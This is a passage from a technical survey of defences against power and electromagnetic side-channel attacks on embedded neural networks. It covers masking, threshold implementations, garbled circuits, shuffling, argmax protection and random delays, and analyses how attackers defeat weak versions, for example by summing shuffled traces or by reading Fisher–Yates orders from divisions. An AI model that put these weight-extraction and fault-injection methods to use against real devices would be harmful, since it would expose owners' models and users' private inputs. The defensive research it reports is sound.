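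The proof assumes that each intermediate value leaks on its own. Real processors can violate this, for example by overwriting one share with another in the same register. Athanasiou and colleagues therefore also ran a leakage test on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The network had two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons and two outputs, which kept the traces short but still used every type of operation in a fully connected network. With the random numbers fixed, the t-scores exceeded 4.5 after 100,000 traces. With the random number generator on, a million traces showed no first-order leakage. A second-order test did detect leakage, as expected with two shares.

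A computer connected to the board generated the shares and random numbers, so the test did not cover the software that would do this on a real device.

### Random numbers and running time

Masking a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ neurons takes $mn + 9m$ random numbers, most of them for the weights. For 784 inputs and 128 neurons, this is 101,504 numbers of 32 bits each. Athanasiou and colleagues reduced the total to nine, regardless of the layer's size. All the weights in a layer share one mask, and every neuron uses the same eight random numbers for its weighted sum, truncation, bias and ReLU. They proved that a single probe still reveals nothing, because the neurons in a layer do not use each other's results.

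Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, can't reuse random numbers in this way within one group. Each comparison uses the result of the previous one, so reusing the previous comparison's random numbers would cancel the masks. A group of four values needs 27 random numbers, but different groups can use the same 27.

Without the reuse, generating random numbers would dominate the running time. Athanasiou and colleagues measured these cycle counts on a desktop processor:

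| Network | Unmasked | Masked, fresh random numbers | Masked, reused random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 128 neurons | 1.1 million | 33.6 million (32×) | 5.8 million (5.5×) |
| Convolutional, 6 and 16 channels | 6.2 million | 50.2 million (8.0×) | 21.2 million (3.4×) |
| Convolutional, 16 and 32 channels | 58.8 million | 238.6 million (4.1×) | 138.3 million (2.4×) |

The often-quoted slowdown of 2 to 5 times therefore depends on the reuse. Even with it, a masked weighted sum needs four multiplications per input instead of one, and each ReLU needs about 130 bitwise operations. A small network ran 5.6 times slower on a Cortex-M4, about the same slowdown as on the desktop processor. Convolutional networks slow down less, which Athanasiou and colleagues attribute to more efficient use of memory. These networks also have fewer weights to mask.

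Masking also doubles the memory that the weights take up. The library uses 32-bit words, so a weight that would fit in one byte takes up eight bytes when split into two shares. The researchers had to limit the network on the microcontroller to 250 inputs for lack of memory.

Reusing the masks may weaken the protection on real hardware. If two weights have the same mask, the difference between their shares equals the difference between the weights. A processor that overwrites one share with the other draws power that depends on the Hamming distance between them, which is always 0 if the weights are equal. The proof doesn't cover this leak because it applies to one value at a time. The leakage test of the reuse version detected no leakage in a million traces, but each layer had only two neurons. Like ModuloNET's leakage test, it also could not have detected a leak that depends only on the weights.

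The weighted-sum gadget could in principle handle part of a transformer, the architecture behind language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply activations by other activations, and the gadget accepts two masked vectors. But attention also uses softmax, which the library doesn't cover. Athanasiou and colleagues left other architectures, such as recurrent networks, for future work.

### Moving fixed-point masking into hardware

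A circuit can't simply copy the software gadgets. In software, the processor adds $x_0w_1$ to the masked running total before adding $x_1w_0$. A circuit might feed all three numbers into one block of adders. If the running total arrives late, the block briefly computes $x_0w_1 + x_1w_0$ without the mask, which leaks in the same way as the unmasked total above.

The glitch-extended probing model, which ModuloNET's proofs also use, accounts for this because a probe reveals every signal since the last register. A probe on the adder block would therefore reveal both shares of the input and both shares of the weight. Placing a register between the two additions prevents this, since the second addition then receives only the masked total, $x_1$ and $w_0$.

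Engineers at the Technical University of Munich used this model for an FPGA accelerator that runs fixed-point feed-forward networks. They started from an arithmetic masking scheme and changed it to prevent incorrect results. Truncation is the most likely source of those errors, since it is the only gadget in the software library that can return a wrong value. The engineers proved the security of the individual modules and found no leakage in a t-test with two million measurements.

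The accelerator ran up to 38 times as fast as masked software, and its throughput was about 4.1 times that of other masked hardware. The proofs cover each module separately, so the evidence for the complete circuit comes mainly from the t-test.

### Threshold implementations and the MIT chip

Another way to deal with glitches is to use more shares, so that no part of the circuit receives all of them. Cryptographers call this a threshold implementation. *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters and Inputs* (Maji, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a test chip designed at MIT.

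The chip splits each bit into three Boolean shares, so $a = a_1 \oplus a_2 \oplus a_3$. In its basic form, a threshold AND gate divides the nine products of the shares among three blocks:

$$p_1 = a_2b_2 \oplus a_2b_3 \oplus a_3b_2$$
$$p_2 = a_3b_3 \oplus a_3b_1 \oplus a_1b_3$$
$$p_3 = a_1b_1 \oplus a_1b_2 \oplus a_2b_1$$

The first block never receives $a_1$ or $b_1$, the second never receives $a_2$ or $b_2$, and the third never receives $a_3$ or $b_3$. Whatever order the signals arrive in, a glitch can combine at most two shares of a bit, and any two of the three shares are random. Two shares would not be enough, because the product $a_0b_1$ already involves both share numbers. Multiplying more bits together in one step would need more than three shares.

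The basic gate would pass shares to the next gate that are not properly random. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0, its three outputs should be equally likely to be any of the four combinations that XOR to 0, but all three are 0 in 7 of 16 cases instead of 4. The MIT gate adds a fresh random bit, which cancels when the three outputs are combined.

Unlike ModuloNET, the chip also stores its weights encrypted and decrypts them in a masked unit, so reading them from memory never exposes them unmasked. It splits the input into shares at the start and recombines only the output class.

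The protection adds less area and energy than the number of extra gates would suggest. The journal paper on the chip, *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, reports an area of 0.159 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process, 64% more than without protection, and 5.5 times the energy. Maji (2022), in *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks*, reports 11.5 picojoules per MAC with protection and 2.1 without. At those rates, the MACs of a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons would take about 1.4 microjoules per image with protection and 0.25 without.

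The 64% includes both memory and logic, whereas the ratios for BoMaNet and ModuloNET count only LUTs and flip-flops, so the figures are not directly comparable. Latency rose by a factor of 1.4 over 50 MACs. Maji's slides list BoMaNet's latency overhead as 101-fold, but that is the delay of a single addition, not of processing a whole image.

In the leakage test, the unprotected MAC showed leakage after about 1,200 traces, while the protected one stayed within the limit for two million. The t-score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so if the noise was the same, masking reduced the average difference in power at least 40-fold. The correlation attacks also failed with two million traces.

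Maji's plots cover the MAC operation, not a whole inference. The chip can run fully connected networks and one-dimensional convolutions, which suit signals such as heart readings. According to the journal paper, the chip also protects its inputs against horizontal power analysis, which combines measurements from many points in a single trace. This matters for private inputs because a patient's reading may pass through the device only once.

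### A processor with masked instructions

A masked circuit built for one network is hard to reuse for another. To address this, Dubey and colleagues (2023) combined a small open-source RISC-V processor with a masked coprocessor on a Spartan-6 FPGA. A programmer describes the network in C, and the processor passes the work to the coprocessor.

Dubey and colleagues added five instructions to the processor. One sets the addresses and sizes of the weights, biases and layers, another loads the image, and the other three start the input, hidden and output layers respectively. A C library wraps these instructions in ordinary function calls. Changing the number or size of the layers only requires a new program.

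Each layer's function call can also turn masking on or off. A company might take most of a network from a public model and retrain only some layers, so only those layers would need protection. The coprocessor uses ModuloNET's arithmetic masking, with one accumulator for each of the two shares. When masking is off, one accumulator adds the even-numbered products and the other adds the odd-numbered ones, which halves the running time.

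This reuse creates a new risk because the circuit now contains a path that adds the two accumulators, and in masked mode their sum would be the secret. A switch therefore sends zeros along this path when masking is on, and registers behind it prevent a late control signal from briefly letting the real values through.

Turning off masking for one layer can also expose the layer before it. An unmasked hidden layer recombines the activations it receives, which depend on the previous layer's weights. An attacker could therefore guess a few of those weights and compare the predicted activations with the power consumption. Dubey and colleagues attacked the fully unmasked design this way. They set all but eight pixels to zero, which left 256 candidates for the weights, and the correct one stood out after 6,000 traces. To protect a layer's weights, the designer would have to mask the next layer too.

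With every layer masked, the same attack still failed with a million traces. The leakage test found no leakage with a million traces in each group, except while the circuit was loading the raw pixels, as in earlier designs. When the researchers turned off masking in one layer, the t-scores exceeded the limit only in that layer and during the input layer.

The system uses 4,797 LUTs and 3,981 flip-flops including the processor, fewer in total than ModuloNET. For a BNN with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs, masking raises the number of cycles from 4,997 to 10,150, a factor of 2.03. (The paper gives 2.077.)

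Dubey and colleagues estimate that a network with 784 inputs and 512 hidden neurons would take 467,000 cycles on their coprocessor, compared with 19.7 million for the software library by Athanasiou and colleagues. The comparison favours the coprocessor. The software figure comes from a desktop processor, although the paper describes it as a microcontroller result, and the library uses full 32-bit multiplications even for weights of +1 and −1.

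The coprocessor also handles only BNNs. For 8-bit networks, Dubey and colleagues propose multiplying each share of the input by the weight, converting the sum to Boolean shares, and computing ReLU with masked AND gates and max pooling with masked comparators. They give no area, speed or leakage results for this version. The proposal has no step for reducing the long sums to 8 bits for the next layer, which a practical 8-bit network needs. A circuit could do this exactly while the sums are in Boolean shares.

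### Garbled circuits

*HWGN2* (Hashemi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) instead uses secure two-party computation. The network's owner prepares an encrypted version of the computation, called a garbled circuit, and the user's device evaluates it without ever having the weights.

For every wire, the company chooses two random numbers, called labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For an AND gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels. The device holds one label per wire and can decrypt only one of the four entries, which gives it the label for the next gate. A label doesn't reveal whether it stands for 0 or 1. The user obtains the labels for their input through oblivious transfer, so the company doesn't see the input. At the end, the company sends the key for decoding the output.

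When each inference uses new labels, power consumption depends on random numbers that have no fixed relation to the weights. HWGN2 also hides the architecture, which masking doesn't. It garbles the instructions of a general-purpose processor, so an attacker can learn the size of the program but not which layers it contains.

Hashemi and colleagues built the device's side on an Artix-7 FPGA and ran a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST. The device can receive the program one instruction at a time or all at once:

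| | LUTs | Flip-flops | Time per image | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction at a time | 1,775 | 1,278 | 3.25 s | 12.4 MB |
| All instructions at once | 94,701 | 52,534 | 0.68 s | 619 MB |

The first version is almost the same size as the unprotected processor, which uses 1,773 LUTs and 1,255 flip-flops. The second uses 53 times as many LUTs. At the same 20 MHz clock speed, ModuloNET would take about 0.15 seconds for a network of this size, so even the faster version takes more than four times as long as ModuloNET. The times also exclude the company's work preparing the garbled instructions and labels.

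The 12.4 MB figure is probably incomplete. The network has about 2.9 million weights, and labels normally have 128 bits. Even with one-bit weights, the weight labels alone would take about 47 MB per image.

The company must also supply new garbled data for every inference, so a camera or medical device would depend on a connection or a large stock of prepared data, which the masked designs do not need.

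Hashemi and colleagues ran leakage tests on power and electromagnetic traces and report that the device resisted both. They acknowledge that other researchers had attacked garbled circuits through side channels by exploiting free-XOR, an optimization that removes most of the overhead of XOR gates. HWGN2 uses the same optimization, but Hashemi and colleagues argue that the attack doesn't work against it because the function is secret.

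## Shuffling the order of operations

CPA compares many traces at the same moment and relies on the device performing the same operation at that moment every time. Shuffling breaks this condition by computing the same values in a new random order at each inference, so a given weight leaks at a different moment in each trace.

### Which operations can change places

A device can reorder two operations if neither uses the other's result. Each neuron in a fully connected layer depends only on the previous layer's outputs, so the device can compute the neurons in any order. It can also add up a neuron's products in any order, since the total stays the same. In a convolutional layer, it can reorder the loops over rows, columns and channels. It still has to compute the layers in sequence.

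A neural network has far more operations to shuffle than a cipher. One round of AES has 16 independent table lookups, while a layer with 784 inputs and 1,024 neurons has about 800,000 products. Shuffling does not change the results if the device computes with integers or fixed-point numbers. With floating-point numbers, the last digits could change because rounding depends on the order of the additions. Hardware that computes many products at once has less to shuffle.

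Shuffling the products hides the running sums but not the neuron's total. If a neuron's three products are 15, 8 and 20, the running sums are 15, 23 and 43 in the original order, and 20, 35 and 43 if the third product comes first. The device always reaches the total at the end of the neuron, and an attacker who sets all inputs but one to 0 makes that total equal to the remaining product plus the bias. A defence that shuffles only the products therefore has to reject such inputs.

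### How many more traces an attack needs

Suppose the target operation is equally likely to happen at any of $p$ moments. An attacker who looks at one fixed moment finds it there in only one trace out of $p$. In the other traces, the power at that moment comes from operations that have nothing to do with the attacker's prediction. The covariance between the prediction $h$ and the measured power $l$ shrinks to $1/p$ of its former value, while the spread of each stays about the same:

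$$\rho_{\text{one moment}} \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{cov}(h,l)}{\sigma_h\,\sigma_l} = \frac{\rho}{p}$$

The number of traces an attack needs is proportional to one over the square of the correlation. Shuffling $p$ operations divides the correlation by $p$, so the attacker needs $p^2$ times as many traces. Dubey and colleagues took this rule from earlier work on ciphers and applied it to a layer of 1,024 neurons, where it gives a factor of $1{,}024^2$, or about a million.

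An attacker can do much better by adding up the power at all $p$ moments of each trace. The sum always contains the target operation, so the covariance returns to its original value. But the sum also contains the noise of $p$ moments. If their noise is independent, its variance is $p$ times as large and its spread $\sqrt p$ times:

$$\rho_{\text{sum}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{cov}(h,l)}{\sigma_h\,\sqrt{p}\,\sigma_l} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt p}$$

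The attacker now needs only $p$ times as many traces. The table shows the difference for 1,024 moments and an attack that takes 10,000 traces without shuffling. The times assume that each inference takes 122 milliseconds, as it does for Dubey and colleagues' network at 24 MHz.

| | Correlation | Traces | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 0.1 | 10,000 | 20 minutes |
| Shuffling, attack on one moment | 0.0001 | 10.5 billion | 40 years |
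| Shuffling, attack on the sum | 0.003 | 10.2 million | 2 weeks |

Cryptographers have long known about the summing attack. *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks* (Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues, 2012) notes that evaluations of shuffled ciphers usually rely on it, and shows that an attacker who has profiled the device can do better by weighing the evidence for each possible order.

Both formulas assume that the other operations are unrelated to the prediction. This is true of the products within a neuron if the attacker varies each input independently, but not of different neurons, because they all multiply the same input by their own weights. If every neuron is equally likely at every moment, the attack returns a mixture of all 1,024 weights for that input. The attacker can ignore the neurons' original order, since swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't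 change the network's answers, but must know which weights belong to the same neuron. The factors of $p$ and $p^2$ are therefore probably too low for shuffled neurons.

### A random start or a full permutation

The shuffling method that needs the least extra hardware keeps the usual order but starts at a random place. With neurons 0 to 3 and a random start at neuron 2, the device computes neurons 2, 3, 0 and 1. Dubey and colleagues added this to their masked network with the Kogge-Stone adder, mainly to hinder second-order attacks. The circuit only has to load a random number as the first address it reads from the weight memory, which added 16 LUTs and 10 flip-flops and did not noticeably change the running time.

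Ten random bits can select one of 1,024 neurons with equal probability. The researchers did not shuffle the 784 inputs because 784 is not a power of two, so choosing among them with equal probability would require a random number generator whose running time varies.

A random start allows only $n$ different orders, while a full permutation allows $n!$, which for 1,024 neurons is a number with 2,640 digits. The number of orders does not affect the two attacks described above, because with either method each neuron is equally likely to appear at each moment. It matters when the power consumption also reveals something about the order. A random start has only 1,024 possible values, so a computer can try them all, and every operation in the trace provides evidence about the same value.

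Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found that information about the shuffled order leaks on a microcontroller running AES. The program handles the random start like any other number, so the power consumption depends on it. The 16 registers that held the data also consumed slightly different amounts of power, so a profiled attacker could tell which one the program was using. In their case study, a random start was sometimes as easy to attack as no shuffling at all. A full permutation held up better because an attacker cannot try all $16!$ orders, about 21 trillion. They still describe shuffling as a way to amplify existing noise, so it does little for a device with very clean signals.

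The result may not carry over fully to the FPGA design, which has 64 times as many starting points and masked values. But that design's start index also passes through a register, and a leakage test with fixed and random inputs could not show whether the index leaks, because it is random in both groups of traces.

### Why a fair permutation is expensive

The standard way to produce a full permutation is the Fisher–Yates algorithm. It goes through a list from the last position to the second and swaps each entry with one at a random position no later than its own. To find that position, it divides a random number by $i+1$ and keeps the remainder. With the list 0, 1, 2, 3 and the random numbers 10, 7 and 5, it works like this:

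| Position $i$ | Remainder | List after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 mod 4 = 2 | 0, 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 7 mod 3 = 1 | 0, 3, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 5 mod 2 = 1 | 0, 3, 1, 2 |

The remainders are not equally likely. An 8-bit random number has 256 values, so dividing by 10 gives the remainders 0 to 5 in 26 cases each and 6 to 9 in only 25. A device can fix this by discarding random numbers from 250 to 255 and drawing again, but then the running time varies, which can itself leak information. The circuits for discarding numbers and dividing by arbitrary numbers also take up a lot of area. For these reasons, Dubey and colleagues chose the random start.

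In software, shuffling takes time both to generate the random order and to look up operands through it. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues needed 362 clock cycles to permute 16 entries, after accepting a slight bias to save time. Looking up every operand through the shuffled list then raised the time for one AES encryption from 2,739 to 30,202 cycles, because the program could no longer keep its data in registers. Shuffling the addresses of blocks of code instead reduced this to 6,934 cycles. The lookups should slow a neural network less, since its weights and inputs are mostly in memory anyway.

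In *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (2022), Brosch, Probst and Sigl applied a full permutation to a network on a microcontroller, shuffling both the neurons and the products within each neuron. They concluded from theory and measurements that an attack on a commonly used network was no longer feasible in a reasonable time. They also added a safeguard against attackers who set the other inputs to 0. Brosch, Probst and Sigl estimated that attacking even a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would require about 47 million measurements, according to *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025).

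That estimate fits the $p^2$ rule. The first layer has 15 × 10 = 150 products, and $150^2$ is 22,500, so an attack that takes about 2,100 traces without shuffling would take 47 million with it. The summing attack would need only about 310,000 if it worked as well as the formula suggests. The mixture of neurons would make it harder, but the gap is wide enough that 47 million is better read as the number of traces one particular attack needs than as the minimum for any attack.

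### Reading the order from a division

An attacker who can read the shuffled order from the trace does not need any extra traces. Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackJack* that the divisions in the Fisher–Yates algorithm leak the order. They used a Cortex-M0+, a very small processor without a division circuit. It divides by repeatedly shifting and subtracting, and subtracts only when the remaining number is large enough, so the running time and the shape of the trace depend on the two numbers in the division.

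The attack works in three steps:

1. Find the end of each division by looking for the code that follows it, which looks the same every time. This gives the running time of the division.
2. Work out the divisor, which is always $i+1$ and counts down by one with each swap.
3. Identify the random number with a classifier trained on traces of divisions with the same divisor and running time.

The classifier identified the random number with 100% accuracy from a single trace. A division takes many clock cycles, so it leaves far more data points than a multiplication, which takes one cycle. The attacker can then work out the remainders and repeat the swaps. In the example above, the attacker can tell from the remainders 2, 1 and 1 that the device used the order 0, 3, 1, 2. After moving the segments of each trace back to their original places, the attacker can run CPA as if the operations had never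 been shuffled. On the same processor, Ganesan and colleagues recovered all the weights of an unprotected network with 32 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 5 outputs from 100 traces.

### BlackJack's shuffling circuit

Ganesan and colleagues concluded that the shuffling should happen in hardware and avoid divisions. Their circuit, BlackJack, splits the operations into bins and randomizes only the choice of bin. With ten operations in two bins, one bin counts from 0 to 4 and the other from 5 to 9. At each step, the circuit picks a bin, outputs its current number and advances its counter. If the random choices are bins 2, 1, 1 and 2, the first four operations are 5, 0, 1 and 6. When a bin is used up, the circuit picks the nearest one that still has operations left.

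The number of bins is a power of two, so the random bits select a bin directly and the circuit doesn't have to compute a remainder. The circuit uses 16 bins per loop, and its four sets of counters let it shuffle four nested loops. It selects the next operation while the processor executes the current one, so the processor waits only one cycle for the result.

| | Software shuffling | BlackJack |
|---|---|---|
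| Extra running time, seven networks and models | 40% to 271%, average 101% | 0.14% to 1.17% |
| Extra chip area | none | 2.46% |
| Extra power | not given | 3.28% |

BlackJack needs 32 million random bits per second, and the area and power figures include a generator that can supply up to 86 million. The paper gives BlackJack's average extra running time as 0.56%, but the seven figures it lists average 0.65%. All these numbers come from simulation and design software, not from a manufactured chip.

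Ganesan and colleagues report that software shuffling added 18% overhead for Brosch and colleagues. Their own overhead looks much higher, which they attribute to the size of the networks. Their software also creates a new permutation for every neuron, so it performs one slow division for nearly every weight.

BlackJack's security claims assume that shuffling $n$ operations forces an attacker to collect about $n!$ traces, one for each possible order. For one neuron with 64 weights and 16 bins, that would take more than $10^{56}$ years at 1,000 traces per second. But an attacker does not need to see every order, because each weight can appear at only 64 moments. By the $p^2$ rule, shuffling therefore multiplies the number of traces needed by at most 4,096. If 100 traces are enough to attack the unprotected network, about 410,000 are enough for the shuffled one, or seven minutes of collection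 at the same speed.

The bins also make some weights easier to find than others. The first operation is always the first entry of one of the 16 bins, so each of those entries has a 1 in 16 chance of coming first, even if the neuron has thousands of weights. For these weights, the rule gives a factor of only 256. Shuffling the neurons as well makes the attack harder, but by a factor far smaller than the number of possible orders.

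Ganesan and colleagues loaded precomputed random orders into an ordinary Cortex-M0+ and attacked 16 weights. Without shuffling, 30 traces were enough, but with it neither 200 nor 1,000 were. A digit classifier rebuilt from the wrongly recovered weights was only 11.7% accurate, against 92.9% for the original. These results don't contradict the rule, which predicts that with 16 moments an attack on one moment needs about 30 × 16², or roughly 7,700, traces. The tests stopped well before shuffling could be expected to fail.

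A formal verification tool that also accounts for glitches found no leak in the shuffling circuit itself. However, the processor uses the circuit's output to calculate the address of each weight and input, and that calculation could leak the order, as the start index leaked on the AES microcontroller.

### Repairing Fisher–Yates in software

Existing microcontrollers can't add a circuit like BlackJack, so Puškáč and colleagues changed the algorithm instead. They hide the remainder behind secret factors, which the device stores in two arrays. For each divisor $m = i+1$, the first array holds a number $s$ that has no common factor with $m$, and the second holds its inverse $s^{-1}$, which satisfies $s \cdot s^{-1} \bmod m = 1$. With two random numbers $r$ and $r'$, the device computes

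$$t = (r\,s + r'm) \bmod m, \qquad j = t\,s^{-1} \bmod m$$

The result $j$ equals $r \bmod m$, as in the original algorithm. For $m = 7$, $s = 3$ and $s^{-1} = 5$, the random numbers $r = 10$ and $r' = 2$ give $t = 44 \bmod 7 = 2$ and $j = 5 \cdot 2 \bmod 7 = 3$, which equals $r \bmod m$. The first step still uses a division, so an attacker might learn 44 and 2, but these don't reveal $j$ without $s^{-1}$.

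The term $r'm$ protects $s$. Without it, the device would divide multiples of $s$. If $s = 3$, for example, $r = 10$ and $r = 7$ would give 30 and 21, whose greatest common divisor is 3, so two traces could be enough to reveal $s$.

The second step uses Blakely's method, which multiplies without a division. It goes through the bits of $t$ from highest to lowest. For each bit, it doubles the result so far, adds $s^{-1}$ if the bit is 1, and subtracts $m$ whenever the result is at least $m$. With $t = 2$, or 10 in binary, the result is first 5, then 10, then 10 − 7 = 3.

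Puškáč and colleagues tested the defence on a Cortex-M4 at 7.4 MHz. Their network had layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. Its weights were random numbers between −2 and 2 with two decimal places, so each had 401 candidates. They varied one input and kept the other six at 0.5. Without protection, a few hundred traces were enough to recover a weight of 1.43. With shuffled products, the attack recovered only the sign, even with 50,000 traces. The researchers suspect that the sign was correct because most of the other weights and inputs in that part of the trace, taken together, were also positive. Tests with other inputs and another weight gave similar results. The number of layers and neurons remained visible in the trace, since the method isn't designed to hide them.

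The $p^2$ rule doesn't explain why the attack failed. With seven products, it predicts that the attack needs 49 times as many traces, or about 10,000 to 25,000 if the unprotected attack needs 200 to 500. The correlation of the correct value also stayed below that of wrong values as the number of traces grew, so noise is unlikely to be the only cause. The running sums also depend on the varied input, and this possibly favours wrong candidates in a shuffled trace. The attack examined each moment separately, and the researchers list other ways of processing the traces as future work.

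The costs are small:

| | 100 neurons per layer | 1,000 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a permutation, compared with ordinary Fisher–Yates | 2.48 times | 3.38 times |
| Extra time for the whole network, compared with ordinary shuffling | 4% | 0.49% |

The relative overhead falls as layers grow, because the device creates only one permutation per layer, with one entry per input, while the number of products grows with the square of the layer size. Shuffling added between 4% and 10% to the running time of an unprotected network. The two arrays each need two fewer entries than the largest layer has neurons, and all layers can share them.

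However, the tests targeted the weights, not the shuffled order. The argument that the order no longer leaks is mathematical, and it has two gaps. One is that Blakely's method subtracts $m$ only when necessary, which is the same kind of decision that made the software division leak. Code that follows the published algorithm exactly could therefore reveal the steps that lead to $j$. Code that always subtracts $m$ and then selects the right result would be safer.

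The other gap is that an attacker could guess the secret arrays one entry at a time. The arrays stay the same from one inference to the next, and the first swap alone determines which input the device handles last, so all traces with the same first $t$ have the same last input. An attacker who can read $t$ could use this to find the first inverse, then move on to the next swap. For a layer with 20 inputs, this would take at most 126 guesses in total. Puškáč and colleagues calculate that such a layer allows about $2^{45}$ different arrays of inverses, which would take about a million years to try at one per second, but this assumes that the attacker has to guess all the entries at once. Drawing new arrays for every inference would prevent the attack but take more time.

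### Shuffling instructions inside a processor

The methods so far require changes to the program. *ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) instead modifies the processor so that it shuffles the instructions of any program. The processor is Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core for small devices. The modified core fetches several instructions, usually four, into a buffer and at each step runs a random one that is ready.

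An instruction is ready once its inputs are available. Programs reuse registers for unrelated values, which makes some instructions appear dependent on each other when they aren't, so ShuffleV has more physical registers than the program can name and gives each new result its own. Memory accesses stay in order unless the core can establish that they don't interfere with each other. At a branch, the basic version stops fetching until the address of the next instruction is determined, which partly empties the buffer and slows the core.

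Narkthong and colleagues ran a weighted sum of five products on an FPGA and measured its electromagnetic emission. They tried to recover the weights with up to a million traces:

| Weight | Ordinary core | ShuffleV | ShuffleV with dummy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 traces | 130,000 | not recovered |
| 2 | 170 | 130,000 | not recovered |
| 3 | 300 | 45,000 | not recovered |
| 4 | 150 | 100,000 | not recovered |
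| 5 | 670 | not recovered | not recovered |

For the first four weights, the attack on ShuffleV left five candidates with equal correlations, so the attacker would still have to guess among them.

This kind of shuffling is limited because a buffer of four instructions moves an operation only a short distance. In simulations with buffers of four and eight, multiply-accumulate operations shifted by between −13 and +19 cycles. For weights 2, 3 and 4, the number of traces needed grew by factors of about 760, 150 and 670. By the $p^2$ rule, these factors correspond to between 12 and 28 equally likely moments, which agrees well with the measured shifts. An attacker who added up the power over those cycles might need only a few thousand traces.

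Narkthong and colleagues argue that the first weights were vulnerable because the test program signalled exactly when the computation began, which a real device would not do. The timing shifts add up, so later weights are harder to find. This is a fair point, but an attacker could often realign the traces at a recognisable pattern, such as the start of each neuron. Whether ShuffleV protects larger networks therefore depends on how well that realignment works.

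ShuffleV made the weighted sum 13.7% slower, and 41.8% slower with dummy instructions, which the next section covers. On six standard image classifiers with up to 25.6 million weights, the slowdown without dummy instructions was between 9% and 13%. ShuffleV added 23% to the LUTs and 17% to the flip-flops of a complete small system on the FPGA, and a test network used 14% more energy per inference. These overheads are higher than BlackJack's, but with ShuffleV the programmer doesn't have to change anything.

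### Shuffling the choice of output class

The last step of a classifier, finding the highest score, can also leak the predicted class. In ordinary software, each update of the running maximum takes extra instructions that are visible in the trace. The last update happens at the winning class, so its position in the trace reveals the prediction.

In *Cracking the AI Nut*, a poster presented in 2025, Wu, Wu and colleagues read the class predicted by a digit classifier directly from the power trace of an STM32F4 microcontroller, without a statistical attack. This leak matters if the input is private, such as a medical reading, and the device does not show its result. As a defence, they shuffle the class scores with the Fisher–Yates algorithm before searching for the highest.

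If all orders are equally likely and no two scores are equal, the positions at which the program updates its maximum have the same distribution whatever the scores are, so they don't reveal the class. With ten classes, the program makes about three updates on average, counting the first score. The attacker can identify the winner from the updates only by learning the order, which the ordinary Fisher–Yates algorithm may reveal through its divisions. A protected version would add little overhead, since shuffling ten scores takes only nine swaps.

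The same visible updates also help an attacker who wants to change the answer. In *Shuffled-ArgMax*, Wu and colleagues used them to time two brief voltage disturbances on an STM32F407 microcontroller. The attack could change the result to any of the other nine digits and succeeded in 56.92% of attempts. Their defence goes through the scores in a random order, checks that the loop ran completely, and verifies the decision a second time. It reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and slightly increased the running time of the whole network. The 0% figure is for all three measures together, so it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from shuffling.

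## Random delays, dummy operations and skipped operations

Shuffling changes the order of operations. A device can also hide when an operation happens by waiting for a random time, running extra operations whose results it discards, or skipping some operations. These defences need little or no new hardware, but an attacker can undo them if the trace shows where the device waited or what it skipped.

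### Timing leaks of activation functions

ReLU is one of several common activation functions. Two others, sigmoid and tanh, squeeze a neuron's total into a fixed range, from 0 to 1 for sigmoid and from −1 to 1 for tanh:

$$\text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \tanh(x) = \frac{e^x-e^{-x}}{e^x+e^{-x}}$$

An attacker has to identify a layer's activation function before moving on to the next layer. In ordinary software, the running time reveals the function. ReLU takes one comparison, whereas sigmoid and tanh need exponentials, which take a small processor many steps.

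Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023), in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, timed activation functions on a Cortex-M4 at 7 MHz, using 2,000 random inputs between −2 and 2 for each function. ReLU took 0.02 milliseconds on average, sigmoid 0.45 and tanh 0.52. The times also depended on the input. ReLU took about 0.3 microseconds longer for positive inputs than for negative ones, a difference of only two clock cycles that still reveals whether the neuron's total was positive.

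### Random delays

Breier and colleagues added a random delay to every activation function, long enough to cover the differences between them. In a plot of the resulting times, the three functions looked the same. The averages, however, still differ:

| Function | Average time without delays | Average time with delays | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02 ms | 6.31 ms | 6.29 ms |
| Sigmoid | 0.45 ms | 6.72 ms | 6.27 ms |
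| Tanh | 0.52 ms | 6.81 ms | 6.29 ms |

The random delay adds the same average time to each function, so sigmoid still takes about 0.4 milliseconds longer than ReLU on average. An attacker only needs enough measurements to average out the randomness.

The measured delays also don't match the description of the defence. The delays in the table are ten times as long as the stated mean of 0.6 milliseconds. The description specifies a normal distribution with that mean and a variance of $10^{-5}$ square seconds, which is a standard deviation of about 3.2 milliseconds. More than 40% of the draws would be negative, which is impossible for a delay.

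A leakage test compared the running times of 5,000 inferences on a fixed input with those of 5,000 inferences on random inputs. It detected leakage without the delays but not with them. Both groups used the same activation function, so the test could only detect whether the running time depended on the input, not whether it revealed which function was used.

The four researchers who proposed the random delays later worked with Tyvodar and colleagues to break a defence of the same kind. They profiled a Cortex-M4 at 84 MHz by timing each delayed function 10,000 times. ReLU took 10.0 microseconds on average, sigmoid 12.4 and tanh 14.5, each with a standard deviation of about 4.5. To identify an unknown function, the attacker models each function's times as a normal distribution and picks the function under which the measured times are most likely. Because the three standard deviations are nearly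 equal, this amounts to picking the function whose average is closest to the average of the measured times.

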